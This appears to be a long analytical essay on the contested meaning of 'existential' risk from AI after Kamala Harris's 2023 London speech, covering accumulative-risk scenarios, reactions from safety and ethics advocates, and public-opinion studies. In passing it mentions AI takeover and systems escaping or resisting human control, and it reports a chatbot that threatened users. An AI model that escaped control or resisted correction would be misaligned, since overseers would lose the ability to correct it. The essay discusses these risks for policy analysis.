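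The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is "Pascal's mugging". If a large enough disaster can make up for any low probability, then anybody can win an argument by inventing a larger disaster. The last row of the table is open to this objection, because nobody can tell a one in 10 billion chance from no chance. Price replies that the objection does not apply to AI, since the probabilities experts have claimed are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer about the total risk, but a particular project may still remove only a tiny part of it.

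A sum of expected lives also leaves out who has a claim to help. It treats one certain death as equal to a one in 8,000 chance of death for each of 8,000 people. Someone who compares people's claims one by one may disagree. Each of the million will die without the first programme, and so seems to have a stronger claim than each of the others, who faces a small risk. On this view, the million might come first even if the chance of extinction were one in a hundred, and people who would never be born might have no claim.

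Societies already use different standards for different mistakes. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. An extinction risk resembles the possible heart attack, because ignoring a real one would do so much harm. The wrongly imprisoned father in Harris's speech falls under the courts' standard, which gives him a right that others can't outweigh simply by adding up benefits.

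Arguments based on certainty are easy to confuse with those based on knowing who the victims are. A government may be sure that a faulty system will kill a million people without being able to name one of them. It could name every living victim of extinction in advance, because everyone would die, but it couldn't know whether extinction would happen. Harris's examples make her audience picture particular people, which encourages sympathy but doesn't show how many others are in the same position.

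Calling either programme "existential" would not change any of these figures or claims, and the word can obscure an important comparison. A hypothetical one in ten chance of a bioweapon attack that would kill ten million people means one million expected deaths, as many as the certain harm would cause, although humanity would survive the attack.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In Harris's argument, the things at stake are individuals, families and institutions. Another way to connect present harms with existential risk is to ask whether they could help to destroy humanity. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* makes the general case that researchers have concentrated too much on single hazards and that less dramatic problems can also contribute, directly or indirectly, to existential outcomes.

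Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies this idea to AI by distinguishing two types of existential risk. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Ord had written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that weaken economies, governments and public trust until some event causes a collapse from which civilization can't recover. She thinks it is a mistake to separate social risks from existential ones, as people usually do, and cites Hinton's remark on CNN about Gebru's concerns as an example.

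Her reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along the connections and grows as it causes further failures. If the system is already close to a threshold, a fairly small shock can push it over. Power grids can fail this way, when the loss of one station overloads the next.

### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. The letters stand for harms that don't end civilization individually: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

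By 2040, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, and small laboratories can design dangerous pathogens with AI. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and plans for a universal basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

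The collapse then happens in stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and financial markets that AI had already destabilized collapse.
3. People protest and riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communications make more errors under the strain, which spreads the disruption.
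5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. So many vital systems have failed together that civilization may never recover.

The scenario shows how one harm can make another worse. Distrust would be a nuisance in ordinary times, but during a blackout it could stop people from following instructions that might save them. Each of the early steps is quite believable on its own.

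The scenario is less convincing as an example of small harms that add up to a catastrophe. A simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids is an enormous event, and someone who worries about the misuse of AI would already count it as a risk. Large wars and engineered pathogens are familiar existential risks too. Kasirzadeh also gives no probabilities, and she says that irreversible collapse could happen without explaining what would make it irreversible.

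### Would society recover?

One objection is that societies usually recover. Kasirzadeh considers a version of it, that past civilizations have collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilization, so a failure in one region can quickly reach all the others. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

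COVID-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most of the disrupted economies started growing again, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections can also help people recover, because they carry medicine, money and expertise as well as disruption. Kasirzadeh's better point is that earlier collapses were local. When one civilization fell, people elsewhere kept their skills and institutions, and a global collapse might leave nobody who had kept them. Even then, the survivors could have centuries to rebuild. To call the collapse existential, she would have to show that something would stop them.

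A second objection is that nobody can track or predict how many small harms will combine. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. She suggests using computer simulations to refine the idea. The plan is sensible, but until somebody carries it out, the accumulative type remains a hypothesis.

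### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They borrow from Ord the idea of an "existential risk factor", something that may not threaten humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

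Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen follow several paths from existing AI to recognized existential risks. One begins with rivalry between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may cut corners on safety and cooperate less on everything else. Their rivalry could also make war between nuclear powers more likely, and AI-assisted cyberattacks would add to the tension. Of the effects they study, the researchers tentatively consider this rivalry the most important because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram.

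Another path is through the information people receive. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold users' attention, which can spread false claims and make political opponents angrier with each other. Deepfakes add convincing forgeries and let guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In a pandemic, people who believe false claims about vaccines may refuse them, and divided politicians may fail to agree on a response. The same confusion could delay action on climate change.

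Surveillance has the most direct path to existential catastrophe. Facial recognition and similar tools give governments more power over their citizens, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that laws were not keeping up with the technology, even in democracies. A government that could detect all opposition early might be impossible to remove. If such a regime became global and stable, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

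Some of the other paths are weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the energy used to train AI models, citing an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a single language model. That equals 125 return flights between New York and Beijing but is a tiny share of the world's emissions, though companies have since trained far larger models. They also suggest that AI could help people design pathogens, an idea they called "admittedly speculative" in 2022.

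The objection about recovery is weaker here, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't have to show that disinformation would ruin a society for good. A country might recover from bitter political division within twenty years and still have been unable to respond to a pandemic in the tenth year. Surveillance also provides a reason why people might never recover, which the "perfect storm" lacks. Those in power would prevent them from changing anything.

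Their claim is also limited because they describe possible causes without measuring them, and they say that any ranking based on their diagram is "speculative at best". They also leave aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, such as by helping people respond to a disaster. Present AI could therefore increase some risks and still reduce the total.

The causal argument also applies very unevenly to Harris's four cases. Disinformation is central to both papers. Biased facial recognition has a smaller part, as one use of surveillance that may weaken trust in the state. Cancelled healthcare plans could matter in the same way if there were enough of them. It is hard to see how one abuser's deepfakes of one woman would contribute to the fall of civilization. But Harris asked her audience to care about that woman for her own sake, which doesn't depend on whether her case endangers anyone else.

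## How did the ethics and safety camps receive the speech?

Groups that campaign on present harms welcomed Harris's speech, though most praised it without repeating the word "existential". The safety camp gave it little attention at first. It discussed the speech at greater length in 2024, when Harris was running for president and people who feared extinction from AI were arguing about whether to support her.

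### "Safety for whom?"

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, attended both days of the Bletchley summit as a civil society representative. On 2 November, the day after Harris's embassy speech, she asked government leaders and AI executives how they defined safety, "and crucially, safety for whom?" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She then told them that, according to Harris, an elderly person's lost health coverage and a false imprisonment caused by facial recognition "are existential".

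Harris had said that such harms "feel existential" to many people, and had asked whether each one was not existential "for" a particular person or family. Kak, summarizing Harris's questions a day later, dropped both qualifications. The questions did invite the stronger reading, but Kak's version left out whose existence was at stake. A listener who knew only the technical sense of "existential" could have taken it as a claim about humanity, which neither woman was making.

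Kak cited Harris when responding to Sunak's announcement that companies had agreed to have new models tested before release. She welcomed independent testing but thought a voluntary agreement would be fragile until lawmakers made it binding. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market, with known effects on work, privacy and information. Harris's examples supported this concern, because faulty insurance algorithms and facial recognition were already in use and a promise to test new chatbots would not address them.

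In her main speech, Kak made what she called "one simple point", that a handful of companies were gaining too much power over the economy and public institutions. She mentioned Nvidia's near monopoly on AI chips and the hold of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on cloud computing, and thought this concentration was bad for democracy above all. None of Harris's four questions concerns corporate power. Kak found Harris's examples useful, but her own list of the worst dangers would have been different.

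Kak was also only one person, and she complained of being "one of woefully few civil society voices" in the room. Her institute's essay on the summit linked existential risks with science-fiction films. She may have used the word "existential" that day mainly because the vice president had just used it and many of her listeners had come to discuss existential risks.

### A letter of thanks without the word

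On 10 November, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published a letter thanking Harris for the speech. Its headline lists the project "and 19 Advocacy Organizations", while the text below refers to "over 15 progressive allies". The letter has 19 signatories including the project, so 18 allies signed.

Two of them are large teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the National Education Association. Public Citizen and Public Knowledge work on consumer issues, Access Now and Fight for the Future on digital rights, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on extremism and disinformation. There are also youth groups, an organization for people who have been in prison and a local political group from California.

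No organization devoted mainly to preventing extinction signed. The closest was Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing courts' use of biased algorithms and in 2024 backed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. But AI Now, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Hanna's Distributed AI Research Institute did not sign either. The letter is good evidence of what progressive campaigners thought, but weaker evidence of what researchers in the ethics camp thought. It doesn't show whom the organizers invited, so a missing name is not a sign of disapproval.

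The signatories praised Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms". They repeated her examples of the senior, the threatened woman and the young father, using a summary from *The New York Times* that lists what happened to each person but omits her question, "is that not existential?" They never used the word "existential" in the letter, and wrote instead that the harms "are happening right now". They added two recent cases to her fourth example, democracy: deepfakes before an election in Slovakia, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader.

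Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Ed Markey also praised the speech on the day Harris gave it. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), they called her inclusive definition of AI safety "a significant step in the right direction". Their approval was unsurprising, since they had written to her the day before to urge the administration to keep promoting civil rights and democratic values in the governance of AI. They wrote about "the full range of harms" but did not call any of them existential.

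These supporters valued the attention to present harms, which Harris's examples provided even without the word "existential". They also did not object to measures against larger dangers. The letter welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, which was to work on those dangers as well as on discrimination. It said the harms were "not only" hypothetical, which leaves room for future ones. The Tech Oversight Project's own introduction was more combative, contrasting today's harms with "industry-led talking points".

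The Tech Oversight Project returned to the speech in July 2024, as Harris gathered support for her presidential campaign. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called her "a champion for AI safety" in remarks the project published above its reprint of the Politico article. By then the campaigners were using "AI safety", the safety camp's name for its own field, to mean protection from "real-world harms".

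### Safety writers in late 2023

Safety writers were mostly interested in the summit. A writer at the research group Convergence Analysis posted *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the safety camp write. The post describes Sunak's speech, the King's address and Elon Musk's interview with Sunak, but doesn't mention Harris's speech.

The post does contain a striking example of the wider use. The writer summarized a summit roundtable on how frontier AI would affect society and reported, without objecting, its conclusion that current systems are "an existential threat to democracy, human & civil rights, and fairness". The writer cut some of the hedging in the official summary, so the participants may have been more cautious. Even so, the phrase is looser than anything in Harris's speech, because it is hard to say what it would mean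 for fairness to stop existing.

Another reaction, on the Effective Altruism Forum, was to the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement that governments signed at the summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a reader graded its wording "maybe B+". The declaration mentioned "serious, even catastrophic" harm, but the reader noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or "literally-every-human-will-die risk". Harris would have scored slightly higher by that standard because, although she also left out a takeover, she said that some threats could endanger humanity's existence.

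Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter under the name thezvi, was less kind. *AI #41*, from late 2023, lists a section called "Somehow This Is The Actual Vice President", subtitled "An existential crisis", a pun presumably mocking her use of the word. Under the LessWrong copy, one reader pointed out that an existential threat is a threat to the existence of something, which need not be humanity. The reader was defending the ordinary political sense of the term on a site where most people know the technical one.

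The same newsletter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI would kill everyone. He had a theory about why some people on the left dislike both AI enthusiasts and those who fear extinction. He argued that both groups say "all of humanity is in the same boat", whereas identity politics requires a story in which oppressors gain and their victims lose. Yudkowsky was not writing about Harris, and the theory fits her badly, since she asked for action on threats both to humanity as a whole and to vulnerable groups. Like Whittaker's guess about Hinton, it also explains why someone might want to hold a belief without showing that the belief is false.

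### Transformer's reading

When Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, the London speech became evidence of what kind of president Harris might be. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, described her likely nomination as probably good news for people who wanted regulation. Its article *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* reported that she had acknowledged AI's existential risks and "called for legislation to tackle those risks". It also quoted her "full spectrum" definition and presented it as meaning that she wanted to deal with present harms as well as catastrophic risks.

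The first half of this is accurate, but the claim about legislation goes slightly beyond what she said. She asked Congress for a law "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation". She had just defined AI safety to include biased algorithms and deepfakes, so a law against wrongful arrests would have met her request without reducing the chance of extinction.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

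Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many consider extinction from AI one of the world's most serious problems. In August, *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election with your time* (alexlintz, 2024) urged them to help Harris win. In the post, alexlintz originally wrote that she had mentioned her concern about existential risk in the London speech, and that she emphasized current harms more but didn't dismiss long-term ones.

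One commenter found this far too generous. The commenter argued that Harris had to mention existential safety, the subject of the summit, to avoid insulting an important ally, but that she then moved on to "non-sequiturs" about health insurance, deepfakes and a false arrest and never came back to catastrophe. In the commenter's view, nobody who really feared the death of everyone on Earth would treat one person's insurance problem as basically the same thing. The commenter thought even Donald Trump had done better, because he had at least described how AI could cause a disaster, with a deepfake that starts a war.

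The commenter was partly right, since Harris gave the threats to humanity a few sentences and spent much more of the speech on other matters. But she was speaking at her own country's embassy, to guests she had chosen, so diplomacy put less pressure on her than the commenter supposed. As evidence that she had dropped the threats to humanity, the commenter also quoted her announcement that developers would have to give the government the results of safety tests, but those results could matter for bioweapons as much as for bias. The last step of the argument depends on reading "existential for him" as "as bad as extinction", a comparison Harris did not make.

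Harris was arguing about what AI safety should include, and her examples are relevant to that. They are non-sequiturs only if the topic is extinction. The commenter was asking whether she would work to prevent extinction, and the examples do little to answer that question.

The post's author agreed with the criticism that the quotations were poor evidence of Harris's personal views. The author revised the text to say that she tended to focus on present harms and had expressed some concern about existential risk, and that by calling personal harms existential she had implicitly given global existential threats a lower priority. The author still recommended supporting her, arguing mainly that Trump posed a danger to democracy, and on AI cited the Biden administration's record, including the executive order and the AI Safety Institute.

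The new passage also said Harris had acknowledged that AI might "endanger the very existence of humanity" and had cited bioweapons and cyberattacks "as particular concerns". Transformer had published almost the same sentence a month earlier, so the two probably should not count as independent readings of the speech.

In another discussion on the same forum that year, one participant thought Harris's questions showed, at best, that she did not know what "existential" meant. Another was pleased that she had called present harms "additional" threats, because this did not dismiss the larger ones. A third suggested that she might take extinction seriously but think it easier to win support for regulation by talking about problems people already recognized. Someone replied that this was possible, but that Biden and Sunak seemed more moved by the risk of extinction than she did.

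The theory that Harris was building support through familiar harms is hard to test, because a politician who cared only about those harms could have given the same speech. Her silence about loss of control counts slightly against it. A commenter under alexlintz's post offered a version that doesn't depend on her private beliefs. The commenter argued that if she was willing to regulate AI because of discrimination, she would probably be more willing to regulate it in general, and that her administration's past actions were a better guide than her speeches.

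These exchanges show that people in the safety camp disagreed about the speech, but they don't show how many held each view. Few people took part, often under pseudonyms, and they were arguing about an election, which gave them a reason to read Harris generously or harshly.

### Opposite reports of the same speech

In both forum discussions, critics of Harris cited Politico's description of her speech as a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit. Other outlets could have given readers the opposite impression. The Independent (*Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*) and Reuters put the breadth of her concerns in their headlines. The Hindu's *U.S. Presidential Election 2024* recalled a warning about the end of humanity, as did Castro's *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation,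 a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI.

| Outlet | How it presented the speech | What a reader might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | Harris wants action on the "full spectrum" of risks | She is worried about dangers of every size |
| The Independent | Concerns must go beyond "existential" fears | She wants to talk less about extinction |
| *The New York Times* | "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris" | Existential harm has begun |
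| Becker's | Harris "spotlights" AI's potential harm in health insurance | The speech was about insurance |
| The Hindu | Harris warned of the "existential" threat of AI | She fears the end of humanity |
| Castro | The United States has endorsed the idea of existential risk | She fears it, and so does her government |

The other headlines on the list of coverage the White House sent reporters could fit either reading. In the Associated Press headline, Harris said that "more must be done right now", and in The Hill's, she unveiled "steps to curb AI risk".

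All of these accounts have some basis in the speech. Within about a minute, Harris explained why people call some threats existential, said "But let us be clear", and turned to the senior and his healthcare plan. A reporter could present this as a warning about extinction by quoting only the words before "but", or as a change of subject by concentrating on the words after it. The Independent quoted both parts at length and told readers that she had set out measures against everyday threats "as well as those to the human race".

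Castro wrote that Harris had "bluntly warned" that the "existential threats of AI…could endanger the very existence of humanity". His ellipsis joins two parts of a longer sentence, in which she was explaining why people "often" use that label. He is right that she expressed no doubt about the danger, whereas Sunak had acknowledged that some experts think it will never arise. But Castro stopped quoting her before she said "but", and he left out the four questions that made up the best-known part of the speech. He mainly feared that governments would not fund or adopt a technology they had called an existential threat.

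The forum commenter thought Harris was abandoning the safety camp, while one of that camp's opponents thought she had joined it. Others complained that she had said very little. Colwell called the speech "14 minutes of waffle" in *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, published in The Spectator, a British conservative magazine.

The Hindu and Transformer both covered Harris as a candidate in 2024, when a writer might have only a sentence or two for her views on AI. "AI could endanger humanity" fits that space more easily than a distinction between two meanings of "existential". This may be why the later accounts lean towards extinction, although Castro had already read the speech that way in an article written soon after the summit.

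### Researchers who saw no conflict

Some safety researchers had already refused to choose between the two kinds of harm. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan were among the volunteers who helped write the May 2023 statement on extinction that Sunak quoted and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to critics who said the statement distracted people from present harms. The essay appeared on 10 August, before Harris's speech, but it addressed a complaint she would soon make in London.

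Brauner and Chan called the choice between addressing present and future harms a "false dichotomy" because the same causes produce both. One cause is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. Their example is an algorithm that an American health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need, but hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care those patients needed. Safety researchers fear a similar gap between what designers intend and what a system does, but in a system capable enough to resist correction.

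Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in place of human judgment. It falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Harris could have used the Dutch case, in which the damage may well have been permanent for some families.

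Some of Harris's examples fit the argument better than others. The faulty healthcare algorithm and the biased facial recognition system fail to do what their designers intended, but the deepfake software does what the abuser wants. Flooding a country with false information usually requires a person with a motive as well as a capable system.

The remedies Brauner and Chan proposed for present harms and future risks also overlap only in part. They wanted independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public oversight of data and computing power, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits had already found bias in facial recognition, and they hoped audits would one day catch a model escaping human control. Human oversight might have saved the father from prison and the senior from losing his insurance plan. But monitoring who uses huge amounts of computing power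 would have helped neither, since an insurer can run a faulty algorithm on ordinary machines. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on the two problems "sometimes differs", and claimed only that there was much room for cooperation.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps are largely stereotypes. It objects to using "safety" only for the prevention of extinction, because this implies that discrimination by police software is not a matter of safety for the people it affects. Harris made the same kind of argument about "existential", but it works better for "safety", because one person can be unsafe in the ordinary sense of the word.

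Bristow and colleagues also list real differences between the camps. They suggest that a root disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People in the safety camp generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build systems beyond human control, while people in the ethics camp think this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. This helps to explain the reactions to Harris. Someone who expects such systems may see a cancelled healthcare plan as a distraction from the threat to humanity, while someone who doesn't may see talk of that threat as a distraction from harms like the cancelled plan.

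They think the camps also have different values. Safety researchers tend to aim at the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. These differences would remain even if everyone agreed on what "existential" meant.

### Did safety advocates change their vocabulary?

Some safety advocates prefer blunter terms, such as "extinction" or "notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy name for the goal of stopping AI from killing everyone. The best-known example is the statement that Brauner and Chan worked on, which used "extinction" in May 2023. That was five months before the London speech, so Harris's broader use of "existential" there can't have prompted the choice.

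The statement came out a few weeks after Whittaker's reply to Hinton, so earlier critics could have influenced its wording. But Brauner and Chan do not mention this as a reason, although their whole essay does not use the word "existential". More likely, the statement used "extinction" because it was a single sentence addressed to the public, who would understand that word but would need a definition of "existential risk".

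"Notkilleveryoneism" was also in use before Harris spoke. It is meant to replace "AI safety" or "alignment" as the name of a field, not "existential" as a description of a risk. Broad definitions of AI safety, like hers and the British government's, would give someone a reason to want a narrower name, but the dispute over the field's name is separate from the one over "existential". The reader who wrote of "literally-every-human-will-die risk" that November was complaining about a vague passage in the Bletchley Declaration, which did not call individual harms existential.

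The safety camp kept using the word "existential" after the speech. Mowshowitz wrote about "existential risk" under section headings about AI "killing everyone". When he compared fears of AI with fears of genetically modified crops, he contrasted an "existential risk" argument, that the crops might disrupt the biosphere, with a "mundane harm" argument, that they might be unsafe to eat. He kept the categories apart by giving the smaller harms their own name, though many people would find it insulting to hear a wrongful imprisonment called mundane.

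He also reported a proposal to change the safety camp's vocabulary, but it concerned "white box", a term for a system whose inner workings people can examine. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, wanted writers on existential risk to use words as people elsewhere do. Applying that principle to "existential" would require them to accept that a democracy or a company can face an existential threat too.

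In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. They cited loose usage as a problem, but they found it in both camps. The clearest trace of Harris's influence is a small change of wording in the revised forum post of 2024. After noting that she had called personal harms existential, the author referred to the other kind as "globally existential threats". The word "globally" is redundant under Bostrom's definition, but the author apparently added it to distinguish the two meanings.

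## How do people weigh extinction against present harms?

Both sides of the dispute over "existential" make assumptions about how other people think. Those who want to keep the technical sense tend to assume that the public also sees extinction as a different kind of disaster, and that Harris's examples therefore blur a distinction her listeners already make. Critics such as Whittaker and Buolamwini assume that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which would be a practical reason to apply the word to those harms. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, and the results give little support to either side.

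### Parfit's question, put to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make Parfit's comparison. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered its death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

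Parfit had expected most people to choose the first difference, and he was right. Only 50 of the 213 British participants who answered this question in its plain form found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers gave other participants altered versions to find out why.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
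| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages show the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, and a dash means the researchers did not use that version. The British sample had 1,251 people across all versions, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The last column comes from only 71 people, whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk.

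Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims. Judged by death and suffering, a catastrophe that kills four in five people is already nearly as bad as extinction, and the zebra and sterility versions make that suffering less vivid. The effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant among the Americans. People also tend not to think about the lost future until someone mentions it. The reminder was that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. Because this pointed participants to a particular consideration, some may have just given the answer it suggested.

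The utopia version goes further than a reminder because it includes information nobody has, that the future will be better than today "in every conceivable way". People who accept Parfit's conclusion after reading this version may still reject it for the actual world. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, the same researchers found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present.

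Most people therefore do not start out with the distinction that Bostrom's term marks, though many draw it once they have thought about the future. This weakens the complaint that Harris confused a distinction her audience already had. But it does not support comparing a cancelled healthcare plan with extinction, since people who judge disasters by their victims have an obvious reason to rank eight billion deaths as worse than one. The experiment included no personal harms, and its scenarios never used the word "existential".

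### Extinction by another name

Surveys about existential risk usually avoid the term, presumably because it might confuse respondents. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list three things most likely to lead to "the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

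Climate change comes first on the public's list of possible causes of extinction, although Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable. A politician who calls climate change existential may be saying what many voters already believe, in either sense of the word. But the question required everyone to name causes, so their answers don't show that they think extinction is likely.

The low figure for AI partly reflects the method. When the pollster YouGov offered a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI or robots. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the idea plausible only when prompted, or may worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves. Awareness has probably grown since. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of the danger, had earlier found that about 7% of Americans named AI in answer to a similar open question. An undated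 later post about its surveys is titled *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

None of this shows what people take "existential risk" to mean. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter wrote a 2022 working paper on the term's ordinary meaning. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues cite it in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), but only where they describe extinction as abstract, vast and uncertain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, still called public understanding of existential risk from advanced AI "an emerging area of study".

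### Healthcare first

Coleman and colleagues came closer to the choice Harris's speech raised by asking people to weigh extinction against ordinary problems. In one study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by their importance for society.

| Issue | Average rank (1 is most important) |
| --- | --- |
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
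| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

People disagreed sharply about extinction, which the average doesn't show. Their rankings of it varied more than they would have if everyone had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In another study, which asked about extinction without offering alternatives, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of it should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society.

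People ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among Americans and 15% in a Chinese sample. When the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be to rank first, the median answers were 30% among the Americans and 40% in the Chinese sample. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths among people now alive, far more than anyone could prevent by improving one country's healthcare.

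The researchers tried twice to change people's priorities. In the first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city first cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when these people chose between spending on extinction and spending on healthcare, education, transport, homelessness or law and order, they gave extinction no more weight than the other half did.

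In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and most of them passed the practice tests. The training had no measurable effect on their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, but they acknowledge that they didn't examine how much more people care about those already alive than about future generations. Someone who thinks a sick person has a stronger claim to help than a person not yet born could understand the multiplication and still put healthcare first. People may also doubt that governments know how to make extinction less likely. Over 90% of one American sample believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but those who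 expect only a slight reduction may not think it is worth much money.

The ranking is more informative than the thresholds for the dispute over Harris's speech. Many Americans already rank a present problem like the senior's lost healthcare above extinction without anyone calling it existential, so an advocate for patients may not need the word to persuade people to put that problem first.

### The distraction argument

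The critics' case concerns attention, which can go to the wrong problem even if most people have sensible priorities. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
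- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes now. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it would have both excited investors and alarmed safety researchers. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. AI companies also respond to present embarrassments. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took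 the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one problem does not always take attention away from another. A rule written for present systems may also make future ones safer. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. A developer worried about bias might spend money on removing prejudiced text from training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it.

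The paper's objections work better against the claim that existential risk is the main cause of the four effects than against the claim that it contributes to them. Even if ChatGPT started the investment boom, warnings of superintelligence could have added to it. Newsom's veto shows that a bill on catastrophic risk can fail, but legislators had already spent time on the bill. A critic also needs only one of the four effects, because any of them could distract people. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from neutral observers.

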